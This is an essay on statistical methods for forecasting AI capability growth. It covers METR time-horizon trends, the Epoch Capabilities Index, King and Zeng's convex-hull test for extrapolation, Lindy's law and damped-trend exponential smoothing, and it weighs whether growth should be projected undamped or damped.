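# Forecasting AI capability beyond the historical data, and whether dampening is an assumption or a finding

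## Why future AI capability levels have no historical precedent

Forecasters commonly estimate what AI systems will be able to do by fitting a curve to the scores of past models and extending it past the newest one. Some keep growth at the fitted rate, while others slow it down or speed it up, and the scores to date often fit all of these curves about equally well. No system has reached the capability levels in dispute, so nobody has observations at those levels that could show which curve is right.

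A trend forecaster first picks a measure of capability, then an estimation window, which is the span of dates and capability levels in the data being fitted. Next, the forecaster picks a functional form, which is a family of curves, such as exponential or S-shaped. A computer finds the curve in that family that lies closest to the data, and the forecaster reads values off it at later dates and higher capability levels than the window contains. Statisticians call such points out-of-sample.

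*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) is the standard example. Kwa, West and their colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how long a software task models from 2019 to early 2025 could complete. They fitted an exponential curve, in which the length doubled every 207 days. If that trend continued, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

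Measurement choices change the estimated rate of AI progress. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because the new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for some older models and raised them for recent ones.

### The two measures

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, timed professionals on most of them, and had each model attempt each task about eight times. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

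probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has an even chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. It also depends heavily on the field. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

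The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each AI model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standardised tests). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks together puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Only differences on that scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark's difficulty to zero, and the published ECI uses a rescaled version. On the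 paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 a year. The fit doesn't use dates, so the roughly linear trend over time is a finding from the scores.

Both methods use a logistic curve to relate success to difficulty. This is not evidence for or against capability following an S-curve over time.

### Date, level and conditions

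A forecast can go beyond its data by covering a later date, a higher capability level, or a period when the conditions behind the data have changed. It often does some of these without the others. A forecast of tomorrow's tide covers a new date, but the water has reached that height thousands of times before. A forecast that AI progress will stop completely also covers only a new date, because the best model's capability level is already in the data.

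Changed conditions are harder to spot because they may not appear on the chart. Two candidates are AI systems taking over AI research, which would speed up progress, and slower growth in computing power, which would slow it down. Some evidence about the first comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. These results cover only one company and use its own version of the ECI. But a curve fitted to models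 up to early 2025 includes no data from such conditions, and it would fit the older data equally well whether or not conditions had since changed.

Forecasts of AI capability usually go beyond the range of levels observed so far, as well as into the future. By contrast, an economist who predicts that unemployment will rise next year is usually predicting a level the country has seen before. Frontier AI scores keep setting records, so any forecast of further growth is a forecast of a level that no one has observed. This is true of both exponential forecasts and damped ones (in which growth slows), as long as the curve still rises.

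Any smooth growth curve amounts to a rule for the growth rate at each capability level. The rate is constant under an exponential. It shrinks under a saturating curve, which levels off towards a ceiling, and keeps rising under superexponential growth, where the doubling time gets shorter. Past models are evidence about this rule only up to the level of the best model, so forecasters have to assume how the rate behaves above it. Every past record was also unprecedented, and the trend continued, which gives the growth rate a precedent but not the level. That precedent helps predict the next level only if the rate does not depend on the level.

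### How far away is a one-month horizon?

To bound a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, stating that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

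Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, which is 10.4 times a 16-hour horizon, or about 3.4 doublings away. That would take about 23 months at one doubling every 207 days, or about 10 months at one every 89 days. The starting point is also uncertain. A one-month horizon is about five doublings from the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval and about one and a third from the top. METR (2026) also warned, in a note on its modelling assumptions, that noise in the task lengths may inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models.

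The 16-hour edge belongs to the suite METR was using in May. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks move the edge outward. If it moved to 40 hours, a one-month horizon would be about two doublings beyond it, and at 80 hours about one. But a forecast of continued growth will soon extend past the new edge too.

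The remaining doublings may not resemble the earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Fithian could see this because tasks of those lengths exist. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observed that, for ordinary benchmarks, nobody can forecast the scores of much later models on suitably hard tests, because nobody has built those tests.

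### King and Zeng's test

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) developed a general way to recognise when a prediction or what-if question lies too far from the data. Their opening example is US presidential approval. An equation fitted to past data can be used to estimate how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation produces an answer for a rise of 200 points, but nobody should believe it. King and Zeng wanted a principle that also covers the cases in between.

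Their test uses the convex hull of the explanatory variables, which are the inputs a model uses to predict an outcome. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the observed inputs. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two inputs, the hull is a polygon with the outermost observations as its corners. With one input, it is the interval from the minimum to the maximum. Answering a question inside the hull is interpolation, and answering one outside it is extrapolation. If the observations are at 0, 1 and 3, predicting the outcome at 2 is interpolation and predicting it at 4 is extrapolation.

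Distance matters because of what King and Zeng proved about model dependence, the degree to which a conclusion changes when one defensible model takes the place of another that fits the data about as well. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give nearly the same value at a point X* in the middle of the data. Suppose that the slope of g₁ never exceeds L₁ and that of g₂ never exceeds L₂. On the way from X* to some distant point x, each prediction can move by at most its maximum slope times the distance, and in the worst case the two move in opposite directions. So, leaving aside the small gap at X*,

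|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

The right-hand side grows with distance, but it is an upper limit, so the two models may still agree far from the data. The proof shows that we can't rely on the data to make them agree. The condition on slopes is mild, and an exponential meets it over any finite stretch.

Two time-horizon curves that are nearly identical up to 16 hours can diverge quickly beyond it. Suppose an exponential and a saturating curve both pass through 16 hours with the same early growth rate, and the saturating curve has an arbitrary ceiling of 320 hours. Below 16 hours, the two stay within about 5% of each other, which is too close to distinguish using measurements with intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's. When the exponential reaches 167 hours, the saturating curve is at about 113. After the exponential has doubled six times from 16 hours, it is at 1,024 hours and the saturating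 curve is at about 247.

Forecasters cannot rely on a confidence interval far from the data. The interval widens with distance, but it is calculated as if the chosen model were right, and there is little reason to believe that so far out. King and Zeng illustrate this with a straight line and a quadratic that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Further out, the quadratic runs well outside the line's interval. Searching harder for the best-fitting model does not help, because the data cover only the range where the candidates agree.

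In a trend forecast the explanatory variable is the date, and future dates always lie outside the range of the data, so every forecast of the future fails the hull test, even a forecast of the tides. How far a forecast can be trusted depends on how far beyond the data it reaches and whether there are other reasons to trust the curve. King and Zeng therefore add a second measure, adapted from the statistician Gower, which expresses distance as a share of the range of the data. Kwa and colleagues' data cover about six years, so mid-2028 lies beyond the end of the data by roughly half that range, and mid-2031 by roughly all of it.

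A time horizon of one working month is outside the historical data whether it is measured in doublings or in hours, but how far outside depends on which scale the forecaster chooses. The data run from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 16 hours, which is nearly 15 doublings. A month is 3.4 doublings further, or less than a quarter of that range. Measured in hours, it exceeds the longest horizon in the data by more than nine times the range.

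### Is the test too strict?

*A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference* (Sambanis and Michaelides, 2008) argued that King and Zeng's hull test is too severe for many data sets in political science. Using simulated data, Sambanis and Michaelides found that King and Zeng's diagnostics often signalled extrapolation when there was no risk of bias from it. They attributed this to what they called the n/k problem, in which more questions fall outside the hull as the number of observations n falls relative to the number of explanatory variables k. King and Zeng's own application illustrates the severity. They took 5,814 yearly observations of countries and asked what would have happened had each democracy been an autocracy and the reverse. Only 28.4% of these questions fell inside the hull.

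King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the diagnostics were working correctly. They reran the simulation and measured the distance from each data point to its nearest match in the comparison group. That distance grew as observations became fewer and variables more numerous, so the questions really were further from the data. They attributed the disagreement to different definitions of extrapolation. Sambanis and Michaelides counted a point as safe if it was a possible value under an assumed population distribution, even if nothing like it was in the sample. Under that definition, a question about 200 would be safe even if the only observations were 0, 1 and 3, provided the assumed distribution was Poisson, which allows every whole number from zero up. King and Zeng conceded that a researcher who is sure of the population,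 of the functional form and of its stability at the new point can reasonably use the looser definition, and that the hull test may be too conservative for that researcher.

For AI trends, the reply seems stronger to me, if only because the n/k complaint hardly applies to a trend forecast, which has one explanatory variable.

The concession matters more because the forecasters are not sure of the functional form at a one-month horizon. If they were already sure of it, they would not need a test.

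Theory can sometimes stand in for data. King and Zeng agreed with the political scientist James Morrow on this in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, replying to other critics, and asked only that researchers not mistake a theoretical conclusion for a historical one. They added that few theories yield a specific functional form from undisputed principles. They also suggested reporting the uncertainty, collecting observations closer to the question, testing the theory's implications closer to the data, or asking a question closer to the data. METR's longer tasks are an attempt to collect closer observations. These steps are not always enough, and the companion paper *When Can History Be Our Guide?* concludes that history holds too little information to answer some questions.

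### When capability is the input

The hull test matters more when a study uses capability to predict something else, because capability is then the explanatory variable. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict time horizons. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using models that METR had measured. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). They then projected a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, for which the line gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

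The best model in their data scored 2.65. The reading at 4.4 is 1.75 units higher, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues checked the line on held-out models, but they chose those models at random from the same set, so the check tests only interpolation, not predictions above 2.65. The interval also holds only if the line stays straight. The researchers call their forecast naive and note that it ignores whatever drives the trend.

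In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolating METR horizons from ECI scores greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. His evidence suggests that the 17 weeks should not be applied to real research. It doesn't show that the line bends, because real research differs from METR's tasks, and AI could have a shorter horizon on it at every capability level.

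Regressions of economic effects on capability would have the same limit. If an economist relates the output of software firms to the ECI score of the best model on sale each quarter, the estimate describes only the range of scores in the sample. At a score 20 points above the maximum, firms might have run out of easy uses or reorganised themselves around the technology, and the coefficient gives no information about either. Adding the date as a second variable makes the problem worse, because capability and date have risen together. The observations lie along a narrow diagonal and their convex hull is a thin strip around it, so even estimating what today's models would have done to output in 2021 requires extrapolation.

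The hull test covers only the variables in the model. If a condition never varied during the window, such as AI doing almost none of the research, a forecaster cannot estimate its effect and will probably leave it out. The test will then not detect a change in that condition.

### Dampening, and leaving it out

Dampening means projecting that growth will slow relative to the fitted trend. A forecaster who expects the next doubling of the time horizon to take 207 days, the one after it 250 and the one after that 300 is dampening the forecast. Forecasters usually use a damping parameter, φ, which multiplies each period's projected growth to give the next period's, so φ = 1 means no dampening.

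An undamped forecast, like a damped one, relies on an assumption about capability levels where there are no observations. It assumes that the growth rate there is the same as at lower levels. METR gives two sensible reasons for fitting an exponential. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. These are good reasons to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but they don't settle whether a ceiling exists, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential.

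King and Zeng end their 2009 reply with Mark Twain's joke about the Mississippi, which had recently been shortening by 1.3 miles a year. Twain extended the trend and found that in 742 years the lower river would be a mile and three-quarters long. We can tell that this trend has to slow because we know roughly what a river is. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how long a task an AI system could one day complete, so forecasters need to give a reason for their choice of φ, whether they set it to 1 (no dampening) or 0.9.

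## The case for extending the trend unchanged

Forecasters who set φ to 1 argue that the fitted rate has held since 2019 without a visible slowdown, so it remains the best guess for the next few years. They rarely claim that growth will go on forever. Anyone who expects a slowdown at a particular date needs a reason for choosing that date.

The latest results still support undamped forecasts, at least for tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America reported that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models did much worse at judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An undamped forecast about software tasks therefore has better support than one about research judgment.

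### From a line to a date

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon h:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. The line fits the 12 frontier models closely, with an R² of at least 0.96. A linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues rejected more flexible curves because, with only 12 models, an extra parameter would probably fit noise. That is a good reason to summarise those 12 models with an exponential, but a weaker reason to expect later models to follow it.

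The 207-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. To get this interval, Kwa and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, redrawing the groups of related tasks, then the tasks, then the attempts, and refitted the line each time. The interval is fairly narrow even though each model's horizon is very uncertain, because drawing easier tasks raises every model's horizon and barely changes the line's slope.

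This helps the case for extending the trend unchanged, because the forecast date depends much more on the trend's slope than on its level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes. At an assumed doubling time of 218 days, reaching a one-month horizon would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

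*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend's slope by allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and this possible bias remains untested.

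To estimate when models would reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of noise and noted when the refitted line reached 167 hours. They redrew the tasks, the attempts and the models, varied the weighting of the tasks, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much people's times varied. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper's introduction has mid-2031 as the upper end and its discussion has mid-2030, which fits a two-year interval better.)

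All of those perturbed lines are still straight. Kwa and colleagues point out that the analysis omits most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and the gap between their tasks and real work. They warn that real forecasts will have larger errors. The two-year interval comes from a projection that is conditional on stated assumptions, mainly that the growth rate stays the same.

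### Messier work

The gap between test tasks and real work would matter less if models improved equally fast at both. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or the risk of an irreversible mistake. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

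OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on real internal research. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style logistic curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that the horizon on real work is far shorter than on METR's tasks and is growing at a comparable rate.

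The case is weaker at 80% success. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The same crude curves support his argument, since they show the horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16, although both figures are well below the lengths of the tasks in OpenAI's two groups.

### Which trend is the unchanged one?

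A forecaster who extends the trend unchanged still has to decide where it starts. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three estimation windows. The last column of the table extends each new rate from the 320-minute horizon METR estimated at the time for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Data since | Doubling time, old task suite | Doubling time, new task suite | One-month horizon at the new rate |
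|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

All three dates come from undamped forecasts. They span 17 months, nearly the full width of Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval. More data has not closed the gap. Poleg's chart of METR's results file, which includes models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all the data and 129 days for the data since 2023.

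Kwa and colleagues chose the long window because the short ones were unstable. Their early work used only models from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three. They then wrote a set of very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the line back to 2019. This made the estimate steadier, but it required assuming that progress in GPT-2's time is informative about progress now. METR did not rerun those oldest models on the new suite, so the 196.5-day figure combines their old measurements with new measurements of later models.

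Starting the trend in 2024 means assuming that the rate changed that year and that the change will last. o3 lies significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006), which is some evidence for a change. But Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend, which was based on seven frontier models.

Part of the faster rate may also come from the tasks. Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progress across that range would look fast on METR's scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, and models since then have crossed most of that range.

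The choice of models raises the same problem. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails once the chart includes the company's unreleased models. The comparison period matters too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

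### The same method on the capability index

Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through their capability scores. Their rate of 0.55 units a year has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and three years of it amount to three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Their conversion from capability C to a time horizon h in minutes is

h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, a 167-hour horizon needs a capability of about 3.74, which the line reaches around August 2027, almost two years before METR's central estimate. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months or slightly less in Kwa and colleagues' fit. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives a horizon of about 1,900 hours, so the 17 weeks that Ho and colleagues project for October 2028 seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours rather than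 shorter working weeks.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by pretending to forecast from September 2024. They deliberately made the test harsh by choosing a date just before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of these models.

They also searched for a change in the rate and found that it rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for calling a change an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the search still detected one 38% of the time on average. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the slower rate leads to a one-month horizon around September 2028, and the faster rate leads to one around March 2027. METR's windows produce almost the same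 spread.

Newer results suggest that the line may already be too low. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic dates from October 2025, the month from which Ho and colleagues extrapolated. If other developers have sped up as much, the estimate of 0.55 units a year is out of date.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander defends the undamped forecast without relying on any particular curve fit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, or S-curve, but argues that we can't infer from this when the flattening will come. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has.

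The rule follows from one assumption, that we have come across the process at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted T years and will last L in total. The fraction already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is

P(lasts t more) = T/(T + t)

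Alexander applies the formula to a geyser. If it last erupted 10 minutes ago, the chance that it will erupt within the next hour is 60/70, or about 86%. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under this formula, it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, which leaves the 22% chance he quotes of it ending sooner. The median remaining life is seven years. He also calls seven years the average, but the formula's average is infinite because a few processes last extremely long.

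A trend ends, in the sense used here, when its shape changes in any way. A seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of slowing down or speeding up within two years, but the law does not give a separate probability for each.

The answer depends heavily on the start date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues cite research that dates the deep learning era, with its faster growth in computing power, from 2010. A trend that began then has an 89% chance of lasting two more years. The chance falls to 50% if the current trend began in 2024, and to about a third if it began with Anthropic's acceleration in October 2025.

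A forecaster must also use the same start date for the trend's age as for its rate. The 89-day doubling time comes from a young trend, so a forecaster who adopts it cannot also count the seven years of the slower trend. For a forecast made in May 2026 from a 16-hour horizon, the faster trend is younger but needs less time to reach a one-month horizon, so the two trends have similar chances of lasting long enough. The 207-day trend was about seven years old and needed 23 more months, which gives it a 79% chance. The 89-day trend was about 28 months old and needed 10 more, which gives it a 74% chance.

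Knowledge of causes overrides the law, as Alexander agrees. A candle that has burned for seven hours and has a centimetre left will not burn for seven more. An engineer could have worked out that the ramjet, the last in a series of faster aircraft engines, would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for a successor. Forecasters only partly understand what drives AI progress. They know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data, or why more computing power keeps producing better models. The law is a starting point for the parts they don't understand, and they should rely on it less as they learn more.

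### Lines without causes

Critics of trend forecasting object that extending a line is no evidence about the future unless the forecaster can explain what produces the line. A company with $1 billion in sales that tripled them every year would outgrow today's world economy of roughly $110 trillion within 11 years. Nobody would believe that forecast, even though the company's past sales fit the trend perfectly. The world economy has its own trend, and the two cannot both continue. We know the company's trend will be the one to end because we know something about customers and competitors, which the sales chart doesn't show.

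Alexander replies that a forecast of slowing also needs a causal explanation. In Astral Codex Ten, he asks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some level to present their model of data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and to explain what earlier modellers got wrong. He argues that anyone without such a model has no grounds for expecting the trend to end next year rather than in ten years, and should use Lindy's law. He also lists forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early.

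This is a good answer to a forecaster who picks a date for the slowdown because the numbers look too large. But it does not explain the trend, and it supports the undamped forecast less than it seems to. Suppose a horizon doubles every six months and growth stops completely when the trend ends. A seven-year-old trend will probably last through the next two years, so the median forecast is the full four doublings. The average over all possible end dates is 2 × 7 × ln(9/7), or about 3.5. Over the next seven years, the average is about 9.7 doublings instead of 14. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every probability and still publish different curves, an undamped one showing the median and a damped one showing the average. If the trend might also end by speeding up, the average would be higher.

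Supporters of the undamped forecast have part of a causal account. Infobae reported that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Even if it is right, it covers only 12 months, about half the time needed to go from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon at the 207-day rate.

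## The case for dampening the trend

Forecasters have three independent reasons to expect AI progress to slow, and each implies a curve of a different shape. Statisticians found decades ago that straight-line forecasts tend to overshoot, whatever the subject. An S-curve that has already passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, also fits METR's time horizons closely. And growth in the computing power behind AI progress may slow.

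### The damped-trend formula

Companies that stock thousands of products need a sales forecast for each one, and nobody has time to study them individually. Many companies use exponential smoothing, in which a computer keeps running estimates of a series' level and trend and updates them with each new figure. The standard version for series with a trend, Holt's method, adds the same amount in every future period. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, gave it a damping parameter. When a new figure X arrives, the computer updates the level S and the trend T:

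new S = α × X + (1 − α) × (old S + φ × old T)

new T = γ × (new S − old S) + (1 − γ) × φ × old T

Here α and γ, both between 0 and 1, set how much weight the newest figure gets. The forecast for h periods ahead is then

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and its sales have been rising by 10 a month. With φ at 0.8, the forecast rises by 8 units in the first month, 6.4 in the second and 5.12 in the third, to reach about 119.5. The bracket never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 here, so forecast sales never pass 140. Any φ between 0 and 1 puts a ceiling on a rising forecast. At φ = 1 the formula gives Holt's straight line, and at φ = 0 it forecasts no change. Values above 1 make growth accelerate, and Gardner and McKenzie thought them probably too dangerous for automatic use.

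A computer, not the forecaster, normally chooses φ. It tries many combinations of α, γ and φ and keeps the one that would have best predicted each past figure from the figures before it. Gardner and McKenzie expected a strong, steady trend to produce a φ near 1 and an erratic trend a lower value.

### The competition record

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis. The series covered company sales, industry sales, national economies and populations, and 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Gardner and McKenzie held back the last 6 figures of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, fitted both methods to the rest, and measured each forecast's error as a percentage of the true figure.

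| Periods ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| All | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping helped more at longer range, but the gains were modest. They were larger in the means than in the medians, which suggests that damping helps mostly by preventing a few very large misses. The rows for 12 and 18 periods cover only monthly series, so those forecasts reach a year to a year and a half ahead. The choice of starting values mattered just as much as damping. Holt's method had a mean error of 22.9% in the original competition, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced it to 18.1% by changing the starting values, before any damping.

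The method has held up well since. In M3, a later competition with 3,003 series, its mean error was 13.6%, according to *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011). M3 used a slightly different error measure, so this figure isn't comparable with the table. The method was not among the best in M3, which the statistician Hyndman lists as Theta and two commercial packages, ForecastPro and ForecastX. But Theta also reduces the trend. It is equivalent to smoothing the level and adding half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, according to *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015).

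Gardner also tried the damped trend on a real inventory system, where it cut the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a method that ignored trends. A straight-line trend consistently overestimated demand and would have filled the warehouses.

### Why damping might work

For 25 years, damped trend exponential smoothing had a good forecasting record but no real theory behind it. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, McKenzie and Gardner (2010) conceded that their original explanation did not establish when damping is the best approach, and proposed a statistical model in which it is.

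In their model, the current trend survives each period with probability φ. Otherwise it breaks and is replaced by a new slope that is as likely to be negative as positive. The chance that the current trend is still running i periods from now is therefore φ^i. Growth in that period averages φ^i × T, because the futures in which the trend has already broken contribute zero on average. Summing this growth over the periods gives the damped-trend formula. A trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, or nine periods when φ is 0.9.

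In 1985, McKenzie and Gardner treated a straight-line trend as basically right and damping as a correction for long forecasts, since no line can continue forever. By 2010 they had reversed this view. They now thought that trends constantly break at random moments, and that a straight line is a good approximation only over short periods.

On this account, a damped curve is an average over many possible futures. Growth need not fade smoothly in any of them, and in some it continues without slowing. McKenzie and Gardner add that prediction intervals should be much wider under their model than under the standard damped-trend method, because the trend can break at any time.

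### An illustration with time horizons

To damp a time horizon, a forecaster can apply the formula to the horizon's logarithm, so that φ shrinks the number of doublings in each period. The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and has been doubling every four months, and let one period be four months. After n periods the horizon is

12 hours × 2^(φ + φ² + … + φ^n)

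| φ | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | Permanent ceiling | Time to a one-month (167-hour) horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 768 hours | none | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | about 223 hours | 6,144 hours | 21 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | about 93 hours | 192 hours | 54 months |

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in φ. Lowering φ from 0.9 to 0.8 delays the one-month horizon by almost three years, and with any value below about 0.79 the horizon never reaches one month. If φ is 0.9 per month instead of per four months, growth is limited to 2.25 doublings, with a ceiling of about 57 hours. A published φ is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster also states the period.

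In McKenzie and Gardner's model, a φ of 0.9 implies that trends last three years on average, and a φ of 0.8 implies 16 months. The current trend has a 53% chance of surviving the next two years if φ is 0.9 and a 26% chance if it is 0.8. Scott Alexander dates the trend from 2019 and uses Lindy's law to get 78%, so a forecaster who accepts his reasoning should damp less, with a φ above 0.9.

The model also assumes that growth averages zero after a break. This is reasonable for spare-parts sales but a strong assumption for AI, where a break could slow progress, or speed it up, without stopping it. If growth instead averaged half its old rate after a break, the forecast would have no ceiling at either value of φ, and the two-year figure would rise from 223 hours to about 414 with φ at 0.9, and from 93 to about 267 with φ at 0.8.

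### Do results from business series carry over?

The competition series differ from AI trends in subject matter. The International Institute of Forecasters sorts the 3,003 M3 series into 828 about individual firms and products, 731 about national economies, 519 about industries, 413 about populations, 308 about finance and 204 others. No category is for the performance of a technology.

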